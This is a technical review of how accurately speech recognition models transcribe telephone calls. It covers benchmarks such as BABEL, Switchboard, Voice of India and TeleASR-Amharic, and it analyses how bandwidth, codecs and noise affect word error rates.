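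The sound surrounding the words also mattered. Adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of a VoxPopuli clip cut Cohere's rate from 30% to 6% and Canary-Qwen's from 23% to 5%. The words in question had not changed, so the models' transcriptions evidently depended on the sound of the whole clip. It is unclear how the models came to work this way. Lebryk and colleagues found no advantage on test speakers who also appear in the public training data, so speaker overlap does not explain it.

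This affects paired tests because many of them start from public recordings. Noise at an SNR of 10 decibels, which barely changes overall WER, cut the share of mistakes reproduced by Canary-Qwen from 22% to 3% but left Cohere's at 29%. Since the mistakes make up about 3% of the words, reproducing them would lower Canary-Qwen's WER by roughly 0.6 points on clean audio, an advantage it would lose in noise. A paired test would count that loss as damage from the noise, even though the model had only stopped copying errors. The 0.6 points are negligible next to the 39 points in the Amharic test, but they are about a tenth of a 5.5% baseline, so they can decide a comparison between two strong models on a mild degradation.

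Lebryk and colleagues did not test a telephone filter, so it is unknown whether narrowband audio suppresses the copying of mistakes, as noise does for some models. Of the models central to telephone research, they tested only Whisper, not XLS-R, MMS or Omnilingual ASR. Copied mistakes contribute little to Whisper's scores on clean VoxPopuli audio.

The direct remedy is to test on clean audio that no model can have trained on. In May 2026 Hugging Face added about 30 hours of private recordings of read and conversational English to the Open ASR Leaderboard. It does not publish scores for individual sets, so developers cannot tune a model to one of them. The default ranking still uses only public data, partly because the two companies that supplied the recordings also sell training data to developers. For paired tests, researchers can record new speech and then degrade it. Marilign and colleagues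 did so, which makes 40.57% a more trustworthy baseline than the 23.25% in their headline comparison.

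## How accurate are the models on real telephone calls?

On the long-established telephone test sets, large speech models get between 14% and 39% of words wrong. On the largest recent set, the best system gets 5% of Hindi words wrong, while an open multilingual model gets 73% of words wrong in Odia, a language of eastern India. None of these sets includes a clean copy of the same calls, so they cannot be used for a paired test.

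### XLS-R on BABEL

XLS-R's telephone scores come from versions trained on calls. For each of five languages, Babu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 30 to 76 hours of transcribed BABEL conversations and tested it on other conversations from the same corpus. A language model built from web text helped choose the words. XLS-R was also pre-trained on BABEL audio, so it had unusually extensive training on the kind of speech in the test.

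| Language | Transcribed calls | Best listed system of 2017–2019 | XLS-R, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 55 hours | 49.1% | 39.0% |
| Tagalog | 76 hours | 40.6% | 29.3% |
| Swahili | 30 hours | 35.5% | 21.0% |
| Lao | 59 hours | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Georgian | 46 hours | 32.2% | 24.3% |
| Average | | 40.6% | 28.7% |

In one sentence, Babu and colleagues report a fall from 35.5% to 21.2% for Lao, but those are the Swahili results. The other figures they quote match the columns as given here.

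On audiobooks in eight European languages, the same model had an average error rate of 11.0% after fine-tuning on only ten hours per language. Its error rate on calls was 2.6 times as high, even though it was fine-tuned on three to nearly eight times as much transcribed speech for calls. The version with 1 billion parameters averaged 10.6% on parliamentary speech and 29.5% on BABEL. Larger models made fewer errors on both calls and audiobooks, but the ratio between the two error rates did not shrink. For the smallest XLS-R, the error rate on BABEL was 2.5 times the rate on audiobooks.

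The telephone may not account for all of that difference. Each of the audiobook languages had at least 17,800 hours of audio in pre-training, while none of the five BABEL languages had more than 179. But scarce data alone does not produce error rates this high. For Kyrgyz, XLS-R had about 11 hours of pre-training audio and one hour of transcripts, and it got only 4.0% of phonemes wrong in sentences that volunteers read aloud. Phoneme error rates are usually lower than word error rates, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but 4.0% is still far below 39%.

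The amount of data doesn't explain the ranking of the BABEL languages by error rate either. Assamese had nearly twice as much audio as Swahili in both pre-training and fine-tuning, yet its error rate was nearly twice as high.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the same kind of speech for OpenASR21, an open challenge covering 15 languages. Teams in the strictest track could train only on a ten-hour dataset from NIST, according to *The THUEE System Description for the IARPA OpenASR21 Challenge* (2022). For the main evaluation, this dataset consisted entirely of telephone conversations, with the two speakers on separate channels. Babu and colleagues' smallest training set, for Swahili, was three times as large.

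### Whisper on American calls

Whisper's scores show how well a model transcribes calls when it hasn't been fine-tuned on them. In 2022, OpenAI tested effective robustness by taking two models with identical error rates on clean audiobooks and comparing them on other recordings. The models were Whisper large-v2 and a wav2vec 2.0 model trained to transcribe on LibriSpeech.

| Test set | Kind of speech | wav2vec 2.0 Large | Whisper large-v2 |
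|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | Audiobooks | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Common Voice | Sentences read by volunteers | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| AMI, headsets | Business meetings | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| Switchboard | Telephone, strangers on a set topic | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CALLHOME | Telephone, mostly family and friends | 34.8% | 17.6% |

Whisper made about half as many errors as the wav2vec 2.0 model on both telephone sets. On Common Voice it made 70% fewer, which shows that its advantage extends to unfamiliar speech in general and is not specific to the telephone. The wav2vec 2.0 model, trained only on audiobooks, did slightly worse on Common Voice, where people read aloud into their own microphones, than on Switchboard, where strangers talk on the telephone.

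Whisper still made five times as many errors on Switchboard as on LibriSpeech, and six and a half times as many on CALLHOME. Its error rate on the AMI headset recordings falls between its rates on Switchboard and CALLHOME, so the similarity between meetings and calls in Jurafsky and Martin's figures holds when the model and scoring are the same for both.

People also mishear calls. OpenAI's team sent 25 recordings of broadcasts, meetings, and telephone and internet calls to five professional transcription services. The best service, which combined people with software, had an error rate 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's, and the purely human services beat Whisper by a fraction of a point. These results do not separate calls from the other recordings, but they suggest that it is unrealistic to expect an error rate of zero for English conversation.

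### How Voice of India was made

Switchboard and CALLHOME contain a few thousand American conversations from the 1990s. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger and newer test from India, covering 14 systems and 536 hours of unscripted conversation in 15 languages. The 306,230 clips come from 36,691 speakers, so the average speaker contributes less than a minute and no single voice can affect the overall result much. The number of speakers varies by language, however, with 7,833 for Telugu and only 320 for Kannada.

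Josh Talks, an Indian media platform, recruited and paid the speakers. After a screening task to check that they knew the language, they talked in pairs about everyday subjects such as travel, farming or education, with follow-up questions to keep the conversation going. The platform recorded each speaker on a separate channel. The conversations are more like those in Switchboard than calls to a bank's helpline, because the speakers aren't trying to solve a problem or reading out account numbers.

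Software then cut the conversations at pauses into clips that average six seconds. To represent the country, the team grouped districts into 139 regional clusters and sampled each in proportion to its population in the 2011 census. Within those quotas, it favoured clips with rare words, giving a word that occurred up to 100 times in the collection a hundred times the weight of one that occurred more than 1,000 times. This makes the test somewhat harder than a random sample of the same conversations.

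Eight of the 14 systems have scores in all 15 languages, four of which appear below. The version of Omnilingual ASR shown has a text-generating decoder and 7 billion parameters, the size Keren and colleagues offer for maximum accuracy. IndicConformer is an open model from AI4Bharat, an Indian research group, and Sarvam Audio is a commercial service from the Indian company Sarvam. The scores are orthographically informed WER (OIWER), which accepts valid alternative spellings.

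| Language | Omnilingual ASR 7B | IndicConformer | Gemini 3 Pro | Sarvam Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 13.7% | 8.2% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Bengali | 22.8% | 10.7% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Tamil | 43.1% | 19.9% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Malayalam | 52.0% | 26.0% | 21.7% | 18.9% |
| Odia | 72.6% | 14.4% | 20.9% | 14.0% |
| Bhojpuri | 31.4% | 35.4% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| Maithili | 48.2% | 24.7% | 25.6% | 24.8% |
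| Average of all 15 | 35.7% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 13.9% |

Sarvam Audio has the lowest or joint-lowest score in 12 of the 15 languages. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest score in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, and IndicConformer has the lowest in Maithili by 0.1 points.

### Speech models in the reference transcripts

Speech models wrote the first drafts of the transcripts used for scoring. In 11 languages the drafts came from Whisper models that the team had fine-tuned. In Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili they came from IndicConformer, one of the systems under test. A native speaker checked each draft against the audio, and other annotators reviewed it in six further rounds. Even so, an annotator who cannot quite make out a word may leave the draft's version in place, and the model that produced it is then scored as correct on that word.

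The scores fit that concern. IndicConformer trails Sarvam Audio by an average of 0.8 points in the four languages where it produced the drafts, and by 6.6 points in the other 11. Its smallest gap in those 11 is 3.2 points, twice its largest in the four. But the team may have chosen IndicConformer for those four languages because it already worked best there, which would also explain the difference. Transcribing a few hundred clips per language without a draft would show which explanation is right.

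The test's makers also have a stake in IndicConformer. Mitesh Khapra, who co-wrote the benchmark paper, is a co-founder of AI4Bharat, as Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026) notes. IndicConformer still finished behind two commercial competitors on average, but this connection makes the small differences in Maithili and Odia hard to trust.

Models also helped widen the set of accepted answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash received the human transcript and the outputs of all the models, listed valid substitutes for each word or phrase, and then pruned its own list. The pipeline flagged any wording that was still missing if at least four of the eight best systems agreed on it. If the flagged wording also differed enough in meaning, annotators listened again and accepted it where the audio was ambiguous. If at least four models had transcribed a quiet sound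 that people had not, it became an optional word.

These rules favour systems that agree with one another. If only one system catches a faint word that the annotators missed, the rules don't help it. Gemini's part in the list could also favour Gemini 3 Pro, which leads Sarvam Audio in Chhattisgarhi by only 0.4 points. But according to Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026), accepting variants lowers error rates by roughly 2 to 6 points compared with a single reference transcript, and most of that presumably comes from valid spellings. Even six points would be a small part of the 22-point difference between the averages of Omnilingual ASR and Sarvam Audio.

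### Was the audio narrowband?

The published accounts do not settle whether the recordings were narrowband. Josh Talks says it deliberately recorded calls over a narrowband telephone channel on real mobile networks. It also mentions filtering out ringing and keypad tones, which fits ordinary calls. Bhogale and colleagues instead describe an online platform with a peer-to-peer interface, whose users often had cheap smartphones and unstable internet connections, and they give no sampling rate. A call over the internet can use a codec such as Opus and carry wideband sound, so the word "telephonic" and the poor connections do not prove that the recordings lacked all sound above 4,000 Hz.

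The two accounts also disagree on smaller points, such as whether GPT-4.5 (according to the paper) or Gemini 3 Pro (according to Josh Talks) drafted the conversation topics. This discrepancy is harmless in itself, but it is a reason not to settle the question of bandwidth from one sentence in a company's article.

Other Indian telephone data show that a "telephone" label does not guarantee narrowband audio. OpenSLR's *1111 Hours Hindi ASR Challenge*, a collection of spontaneous, telephone-quality Hindi speech, contains files sampled at 8 to 48 kHz, and only 61% of the transcribed portion is at 8 kHz. The rest may include upsampled narrowband calls, so a file's sampling rate does not show whether its audio is narrowband either. Josh Talks has put sample clips from Voice of India online, so outsiders could check their spectrograms for energy above 4,000 Hz.

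For now, Voice of India is good evidence about spontaneous Indian speech on people's own phones, but weak evidence about how much an 8 kHz line reduces accuracy. *Responsible ASR* (Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher Hindi error rates on customer-service calls known to be at 8 kHz, from 36.9% for Google's telephone recogniser to 49.2% for unmodified Whisper large-v3. The two tests have no system in common and score errors differently, with *Responsible ASR* using ordinary WER, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the telephone channel.

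### The contrast with read speech

Josh Talks also compared six systems on Voice of India and on FLEURS, a public test set in which people read sentences from Wikipedia. Josh Talks reports inconsistent overall figures for this comparison but gives a full set for Tamil.

| System | FLEURS, read Tamil | Voice of India, Tamil | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.4% | 15.7% | +4.3 points |
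| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 19.9% | +7.8 points |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 13.8% | 20.4% | +6.6 points |
| Sarvam Audio | 14.2% | 14.2% | 0 points |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 18.6% | 64.2% | +45.6 points |
| Deepgram Nova 3 | 24.3% | 67.8% | +43.5 points |

A customer choosing by FLEURS would rank Sarvam Audio fourth, although it makes the fewest errors on the conversations. GPT-4o Transcribe is only slightly behind Sarvam Audio on FLEURS but makes more than four times as many errors on the conversations.

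Sarvam Audio may still be less accurate on conversation, even though its two scores are identical, because the columns use different metrics. The FLEURS column is ordinary WER, while the Voice of India column is OIWER, which lowers Tamil error rates considerably. Scoring FLEURS with OIWER too would almost certainly lower its figures and widen every difference in the table, although the reduction may be smaller because Wikipedia sentences probably leave less room for spelling variation than everyday talk.

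Josh Talks takes the new ranking as a sign that developers have overfitted their models to FLEURS. Some may have, but the Tamil results are not strong evidence of it. Overfitting should produce an unusually good FLEURS score followed by a large drop. The three systems with the best FLEURS scores lose between 4 and 8 points, and the two with the worst FLEURS scores lose the most. A model that is weak in Tamil and can only just transcribe careful reading would show the same large loss.

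### Poor audio and short replies

Bhogale and colleagues sorted the clips into four equal groups by DNSMOS, the automatic estimate of how listeners would rate a recording. From the best group to the worst, the error rate rose from 15.3% to 25.2% for ElevenLabs Scribe v2 and from 13.4% to 23.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, roughly a 1.7-fold increase for each. Every system the team plotted made more errors as the estimated quality fell.

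Callers probably experience a wider range than this, because even the worst quarter of the benchmark contains only clips that passed the team's filters. Before building the test, the team discarded clips with low DNSMOS ratings, and Josh Talks reports keeping only a small share of noisy audio, typically 3% to 7% per language. The team also dropped clips that language-identification software, including a version of MMS, did not assign to the expected language. Such software presumably fails most often on unclear speech, strong accents and sentences full of English words, which recognisers also find difficult.

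Differences in dialect between the four groups may also account for some of the ten points. Voice of India's results vary by much more than ten points between districts, from about 4% to 44%.

Short clips increased errors nearly as much as poor sound did. Amazon Transcribe got 10.5% of words wrong in clips longer than five seconds and 18.7% in clips shorter than two, and Microsoft's recogniser showed almost the same rise. A short clip gives a system little context for deciding between similar words. Callers answer many questions with a word or two, so short clips would still be common on a better line.

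Speaking rate had a smaller effect. IndicConformer's error rate was lowest at moderate speeds (24.8%) and rose to about 27.5% for both slow and very fast speech. Slow speakers may hesitate and restart more often, which would explain the higher error rate on slow speech.

### Differences between languages and between systems

The choice of system matters about as much as the language. Across the 15 languages, Sarvam Audio's error rate ranges from 5.0% to 24.8% and Omnilingual ASR's from 13.7% to 72.6%. In Hindi, the easiest language for nearly all 14 systems, error rates range from 5.0% to 33.9%. The spread is widest in Gujarati, where Sarvam Audio has an error rate of 12.8% and GPT-4o mini Transcribe reaches 296% because it writes far more words than the speakers said.

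Comparing systems on the same language also helps show whether errors come from difficult speech or a failing model. Every system with a score in Maithili gets at least 24% of the words wrong, so something about the recordings, the language or the supply of training data makes it hard for all of them. In Odia, three of the four systems in the main table have error rates between 14% and 21%, so the audio is intelligible enough, and Omnilingual ASR's 72.6% must come mainly from the model or the way the team ran it. A larger model helps only a little, since going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters lowers Omnilingual ASR's average error rate across languages from 40.4% to 35.7%.

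A simpler explanation for IndicConformer's 35.4% in Bhojpuri may be that the score partly reflects missing support for the dialect. The team used a system's own setting for a dialect if it had one, and otherwise used prompts or the Hindi setting. A system set to Hindi tends to turn Bhojpuri words into Hindi ones.

In August 2026 Josh Talks published a draft with new scores for 13 systems on the same 536 hours. Most error rates were lower than in April. Omnilingual ASR's rate fell from 13.7% to 9.6% on Hindi, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 6.0% to 4.7%. Much of the fall probably comes from revised scoring, because several unrelated systems improved together, including open models, which do not change once downloaded. Differences of a few points between the April and August tables are therefore weak evidence of progress in recognition.

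Comparisons within the August table are safer. Sarvam's newer model, Saaras v3, averages 9.8% over the 14 languages in the draft, against 12.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 16.6% for IndicConformer and 32.1% for Omnilingual ASR. Three systems stay below 20% in every language listed, which none did in April. But the August list omits Maithili, where the best score in April was 24.7%.

The large differences remained under the new scoring. Saaras v3 gets 3.8% of words wrong in Hindi and 17.9% in Bhojpuri, a rate nearly five times as high. In Odia, it gets 11.1% wrong, while Omnilingual ASR still gets 72.3% wrong.

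## What does the telephone channel do to recognition?

A telephone line removes the higher frequencies of speech, adds coding errors and sometimes drops whole stretches of sound. In paired tests, the effect on accuracy varies widely. A filter that imitates the narrow frequency band of a landline barely affected two Hindi recognisers. A simulation of a fairly good mobile line raised the word error rate of one version of Omnilingual ASR in Amharic from 32% to 84%.

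### Sounds that lose their cues

The band limit does the most damage to fricatives, the consonants made by forcing air through a narrow gap. *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice* (Monson, Hunter and colleagues, 2014) reviews measurements of the frequencies at which each fricative's noise is strongest.

| Sound | English example | Strongest at about |
|---|---|---|
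| f | fin | 8,000 Hz |
| th (voiceless) | thin | 8,000 Hz |
| v | van | 7,500 Hz |
| th (voiced) | then | 7,000 Hz |
| s, z | sip, zip | 7,000 Hz |
| sh, zh | ship, measure | 4,000 Hz |

A classic telephone line cuts off at about 3,400 Hz, below all of these peaks except that of "sh" for a typical man. The "sh" peak averages 3,300 Hz for men and 4,300 Hz for women, so the line removes it for a typical woman. "F" and "th" are hard to tell apart even on a wideband call. In one set of measurements in the review, the two differed significantly only in the bands around 8,000 and 10,000 Hz. Audio sampled at 16 kHz leaves out most of that range.

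Speech stays intelligible without these peaks because a fricative also changes the edges of the vowels next to it, and because the rest of the sentence usually rules out the alternatives. In early listening tests at Bell Laboratories, accuracy was still about 95% after a filter removed everything above 4,000 Hz, which is part of the reason engineers settled for a narrow telephone band. Context helps listeners less with new words, and a recogniser has a similar problem with a caller's surname. In an experiment that Monson and colleagues describe, children needed three times as many repetitions to learn invented words with a filter cutoff of 4,000 Hz as with one of 9,000 Hz.

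When the frequency band is narrow, listeners and machines have trouble with some of the same sounds. *Detection, Speech Recognition, Loudness, and Preference Outcomes* compared a full and a narrow band in background noise for 15 people using a hearing aid. The wider band helped most with "s", which listeners identified correctly in 78 more of 120 trials. *Vibravox* (2024) covers automatic recognition of French speech sounds from several kinds of sensor. With an ordinary microphone, the recogniser typically confused similar vowels. With a narrow-band sensor on the temple, which picks up vibrations through the head, it most often missed "s" and "t". The loss of high frequencies should produce this pattern, although a temple sensor is not a telephone and its own noise may hide some sounds.

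### Features learned from wideband speech

Upsampling a call to 16 kHz leaves the range above 4,000 Hz empty, which is rare in the audio that most large models learn from. In wideband audio, an "s" has most of its energy above 4,000 Hz, while a pause has little energy at any frequency. A call lacks that upper range, so the "s" has little energy left, and the features a model computes for it move towards those of a pause or a breath.

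Losing the high frequencies can also affect sounds whose frequencies the telephone channel keeps. The feature encoder in the wav2vec 2.0 design uses layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of all the filters at a given moment so that together they have a fixed mean and spread. If the filters that respond to high frequencies output almost nothing, the mean and spread before rescaling change, which changes the rescaled outputs of the other filters.

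A recogniser trained on calls can learn to work with such features. *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Pretrained Representations for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) tested this with networks pre-trained on 16 kHz recordings of English read aloud. Recognisers using these networks' features were trained on about 260 hours of Switchboard calls, upsampled from 8 kHz. A comparison recogniser used hand-designed filterbank features, which measure the energy in each frequency band and require no pre-training.

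| Features | Switchboard calls | CALLHOME calls |
|---|---|---|
| Filterbank, no pre-training | 8.4% | 15.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 7.9% | 14.9% |
| HuBERT | 7.3% | 18.1% |

Six other pre-trained networks did no better than the filterbank on either set of calls. Pre-training helped much more on CHiME-4, a set of wideband recordings of people reading in noisy places, where HuBERT lowered the error rate from 15.8% to 10.2% when the recogniser used five microphones. Calls differ from audiobooks in speaking style as well as bandwidth, so the empty upper band may not be the only reason pre-training helped less on calls. All these networks are English-only and older than XLS-R or Whisper.

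HuBERT-style networks are pre-trained to predict which of a fixed set of sound units fills a hidden stretch of audio. *Channel-Aware Pretraining of Joint Encoder-Decoder Self-Supervised Model for Telephonic-Speech ASR* (2022) changes this pre-training by giving narrowband and wideband speech separate sets of units, so that an "s" on the telephone does not have to share a unit with a full-band "s" that has a very different spectrum.

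### Lost information or an unfamiliar signal

A model may make more errors on telephone audio because the line has removed information, or because the information is still there in a form the model has not learned to use. Retraining can help with the second problem, but no recogniser can restore information that the line has removed.

Retraining also gives a way to estimate the two shares. Let f be a model trained on clean speech, g the same model retrained on telephone audio, and E the error rate. The loss then splits into

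$$E_f(\text{phone})-E_f(\text{clean})=\underbrace{E_f(\text{phone})-E_g(\text{phone})}_{\text{unfamiliar signal}}+\underbrace{E_g(\text{phone})-E_f(\text{clean})}_{\text{lost information, at most}}.$$

The last term is only an upper limit because a better training method might lower g's error rate further. The estimate is also inaccurate if retraining improves the model in general, for example by exposing it to more speech in the test language.

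Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Role of Audio Channels in ASR Performance Degradation*, tried this approach on microphones. They used recordings of Hakka, a Chinese language spoken in Taiwan, made on eight devices at once. They fine-tuned Whisper small on one device at a time and tested each version on all eight. The devices kept much the same ranking whichever of them had supplied the training data. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, each version should have done best on its own device, so the team concluded that the properties of the signal matter more than the mismatch between training and test devices.

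The error rates for individual devices suggest that both matter. The version tuned to a professional condenser microphone had a CER of 1.64% on that microphone and 4.40% on a webcam. Tuning to the webcam instead lowered these rates to 1.14% and 2.32%. The webcam therefore went from 2.7 times as many errors as the condenser microphone to twice as many, so familiarity removed less than half of the relative gap. Webcams and telephones damage speech in different ways, though, so these proportions do not carry over to calls.

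### Hindi recognisers, one factor at a time

In June 2026, Basu and colleagues published tests of Hindi speech recognition in which they changed one property of the audio at a time. They degraded 16 kHz recordings of read speech and ran each version through two recognisers, IndicConformer's Hindi model and a version of Whisper large-v3 fine-tuned on Hindi. Neither model was trained on the degraded audio. The team plotted the error rates as curves and described the results in words.

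| Condition | Processing | Effect on WER |
|---|---|---|
| GSM ("2G") | Downsampling to 8 kHz, GSM coding and decoding | Consistently higher |
| Narrowband ("3G") | Filter at 3,400 Hz, resampling to 8 kHz, no codec | Close to the original |
| Wideband ("4G") | Filter at 8,000 Hz, sampling at 16 kHz, no codec | Close to the original |
| Opus ("5G") | Opus coding and decoding | Slightly higher |
| 10 or 12 even bits | Fewer, evenly spaced amplitude levels | Stable |
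| 8 even bits | The same | Sharply higher |
| 6 even bits | The same | Much higher still |

In Basu and colleagues' narrowband test, removing everything above 3,400 Hz hardly changes accuracy. They conclude that bandwidth is the most important audio factor and recommend wideband codecs, but this result does not fit that conclusion. The GSM condition has a similar band limit and adds a codec, so most of its extra errors probably come from the codec. GSM approximates the voice at a low bitrate, which can blur sounds well inside the telephone band.

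The wideband result was close to guaranteed, because a filter at 8,000 Hz removes essentially nothing from a file sampled at 16 kHz. A real wideband call over AMR-WB loses frequencies above about 7,000 Hz and goes through a codec, and the test simulated neither effect. The Opus result is hard to apply because the team does not give the bitrate, and Opus's effect depends heavily on it.

G.711's unevenly spaced levels protect it from the sharp rise in errors at eight bits. Suppose speech in a recording averages 5% of the maximum height and a soft "f" is 30 decibels quieter, at about 0.16%. With 256 evenly spaced levels, the first level above zero is at 0.78%, so rounding sets every sample below 0.39% to zero and silences most of the "f". On the µ-law curve, the levels at that height are only about 0.024% apart, so the "f" survives with a typical error of 4% or 5% of its size. The Hindi recognisers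 were already stable at 10 bits with evenly spaced levels, which are coarser than G.711's close to silence. G.711's rounding alone should therefore reduce their accuracy very little, although Basu and colleagues did not test it.

### Amharic dialogues over simulated lines

TeleASR-Amharic, which Marilign and colleagues released in October 2026, combines several kinds of damage in each telephone condition. The team used transcribed customer calls, text messages, frequently asked questions and training material for call-centre agents to generate ten-turn dialogues full of numbers, names and common telecom problems. Experts from Ethio Telecom checked the dialogues. Pairs of paid speakers then recorded them as customer and agent, using smartphones in the same studio. The dataset contains 30.6 hours of speech, 61% of it from women.

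Software then produced degraded versions of the recordings.

| Condition | Frequencies kept | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient room noise | All | Low-level broadband noise, sometimes with slow changes in volume |
| Distant microphone | All | 15 decibels quieter |
| Harsh environment | All | 12 decibels quieter, stronger noise, volume rising and falling every 3 seconds |
| "Wideband phone (VoLTE)" | 200 to 3,500 Hz, sampled at 16 kHz | 2.5:1 compression, low-level noise, 50 Hz hum |
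| Randomised phone, standard | From 200–400 Hz up to 3,000–4,000 Hz | Random amounts of compression, noise and hum |
| Randomised phone, severe | From 300–600 Hz up to 2,000–2,800 Hz | As above, plus overdrive and one to five dropouts of 20 to 400 milliseconds |
| "Narrowband 2G with packet loss" | 400 to 2,500 Hz, sampled at 8 kHz | 6:1 compression, overdrive, heavy noise, hum, one to three dropouts of 50 to 200 milliseconds |

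Compression here means dynamic-range compression, which reduces the difference between loud and quiet passages. At 2.5:1, a sound that was 10 decibels above a set threshold ends up 4 decibels above it. Overdrive flattens the peaks of the waveform, as an overloaded amplifier does, which adds frequencies the speaker never produced. None of the conditions, including the one called 2G, uses a speech codec. The 2G condition also keeps a much narrower range of frequencies than a real 2G call, which extends to roughly 3,400 Hz.

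The team tested each model as released. In the table, a dash marks a score that they show only in a chart.

| Model | Clean studio | Distant microphone | "Wideband phone" | Randomised phone | "2G with packet loss" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethio-ASR-Amharic | 40.57% | 40.59% | 49.29% | 50.67% | 79.36% |
| Ethio-ASR-Multilingual 600M | – | – | 59.35% | 60.78% | 92.13% |
| Omnilingual ASR, LLM, 7B | 31.59% | 31.81% | 84.33% | – | – |
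| Omnilingual ASR, CTC, 7B | – | – | – | – | 68.03% |
| Omnilingual ASR, CTC, 3B | – | – | – | – | 68.52% |

"LLM" marks the version of Omnilingual ASR with a text-generating decoder. This version is the most accurate model on clean studio speech, but its error rate rises by 53 points on the "wideband phone", compared with 9 points for Ethio-ASR-Amharic. Lower volume alone makes almost no difference to either model, so the losses on the simulated lines must have other causes.

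The 7B CTC model has the lowest error rate on the 2G condition, but at 68% it is still far too high for a usable transcript. Its error rate averages 58.32% over all eight test conditions and about 57% over the seven other than 2G. It therefore loses only 11 points on 2G, partly because it was already inaccurate on the other conditions. Ethio-ASR-Amharic averages about 42% on those seven conditions and loses 37 points. A CTC model ties letters closely to sound, which may also help when a decoder would start to write plausible but wrong text. The CTC design doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, however, and the table doesn't include the decoder version's score on 2G.

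Model size predicts little about accuracy here. Of two smaller multilingual Ethio-ASR models, the one with 94 million parameters has a WER of 99.39% on the 2G condition, and the one with 300 million has a WER of 132.75%.

### Why the two studies disagree about mild band-limiting

The Hindi "narrowband" and Amharic "wideband phone" conditions have almost the same upper frequency limit, 3,400 Hz and 3,500 Hz respectively. The Amharic label is misleading because the condition has the sampling rate of a wideband call but the bandwidth of an ordinary narrowband one.

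Most of the disagreement probably comes from the noise, hum and compression that Marilign and colleagues add to the Amharic audio besides narrowing the band. The Hindi test only filters and resamples. In the ambient room condition, which adds noise but keeps the full band, the versions of Omnilingual ASR get between 64% and 90% of words wrong, and the 7B decoder model's error rate rises by at least 33 points. The low-level noise may not be equally loud in the room and telephone conditions, so this result doesn't show exactly how much of the 53 points comes from noise, but it does show that the narrow band need not be the main cause.

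The order of the steps also matters. Marilign and colleagues describe adding the broadband noise after the filter, so it also covers the frequencies above 3,500 Hz. In a real narrowband call, that range is empty after upsampling, but the simulated line has a constant hiss where "s" and "f" would normally appear. A model could confuse the hiss with those sounds.

The languages and models differ as well. Native Hindi words have few fricatives. "F" and "z" occur mainly in loanwords, and Hindi has no "th" as in "thin". Amharic uses "f", "s", "z", "sh" and an ejective "s", so the same filter may remove more of what distinguishes its words. Both Hindi recognisers had specialised training in Hindi, and the Hindi recordings were read sentences rather than dialogues with account numbers. Ethio-ASR-Amharic, the most specialised of the Amharic models, also had the smallest known loss on the "wideband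 phone".

Applying the 200 to 3,500 Hz filter to the Amharic dialogues, with nothing added, would show how much each difference contributes. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper and MMS with low-pass filters, the mildest of which cuts at 4,000 Hz, but it reports the average over a larger group of changes that includes making the recording up to 40 times louder and removing everything above 500 Hz. Its score divides the added WER by an estimate of how much the sound quality fell, so lower is better. On Spanish, Whisper large-v2 scored 19.4, MMS 27.9 and the much smaller Whisper base 133.2. This suggests that larger Whisper models are more robust to altered audio, but it doesn't show how much accuracy any of these models loses to a telephone filter.

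### Codecs and bitrates

Two teams at Amazon have measured how recognition changes with the bitrate of Opus. Khare, Sundaram and Wu (2020), in *Multi-Channel Acoustic Modeling Using Mixed Bitrate Opus Compression*, used 33,000 recordings of people speaking to a device from a distance. Their recogniser, an older type of neural network, combined audio from two microphones and was trained on 620 hours of speech. Büthe, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *NoLACE*, tested an English recogniser on clean LibriSpeech audiobooks, where its WER was 2.01% without coding.

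| Opus bitrate (bits per second) | Relative rise in WER, speech from a distance | Relative rise in WER, audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | – | 53% |
| 8,000 | 202% | – |
| 9,000 | – | 7% |
| 12,000 | – | 3% |
| 16,000 | 13% | – |
| 20,000 | – | 1% |
| 32,000 | 7% | – |
| 128,000 | 2% | – |

In the first test, errors rose sharply at 8,000 bits a second, where Opus switched to narrowband and dropped everything above 4,000 Hz. Büthe and colleagues built their system around Opus in wideband mode, and presumably tested it that way. At 6,000 bits a second, their recogniser made about one and a half times as many errors as on uncoded speech, while the older recogniser in the first test made three times as many at 8,000. The recordings and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the figures suggest that the older recogniser lost more accuracy from the missing upper band than from the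 low bit rate.

The older model's loss seems to contradict the Hindi result, in which a narrow band did little damage. If two modern recognisers can work with the frequencies below 3,400 Hz, much of that loss was probably due to unfamiliarity with narrowband speech, since Khare and colleagues had trained the model only on wideband audio. They did not report results for a version trained on narrowband audio, which would have tested this explanation directly.

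Khare and colleagues did retrain at 16,000 bits a second, where the WER had risen by 12.6%. Training a model entirely on audio at that bitrate reduced the rise to 10.0%, and they attribute the remainder to information lost in the coding. But another of their models, trained on a mixture of bitrates that included uncompressed speech, had a rise of only 7.9% on the same test audio, so at least 2 of the 10 points were recoverable. They suggest that a model trained only on the coded audio never learns from the high-frequency detail in the mixture.

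The available figures for AMR-NB, the standard narrowband codec of mobile networks, measure how precisely a model locates word boundaries, not whether it recognizes the words. In *Where Words Begin and End* (2026), half of the training clips went through a simulated telephone condition, but AMR-NB was not among the codecs. On TIMIT, a collection of English sentences read aloud, the average error was 10.5 milliseconds in clean audio and 12.9 milliseconds over AMR-NB at 12,200 bits a second. Adding AMR-NB to the training brought the error over the codec down only to 12.6 milliseconds, so the paper attributes what remains of the increase to lost information.

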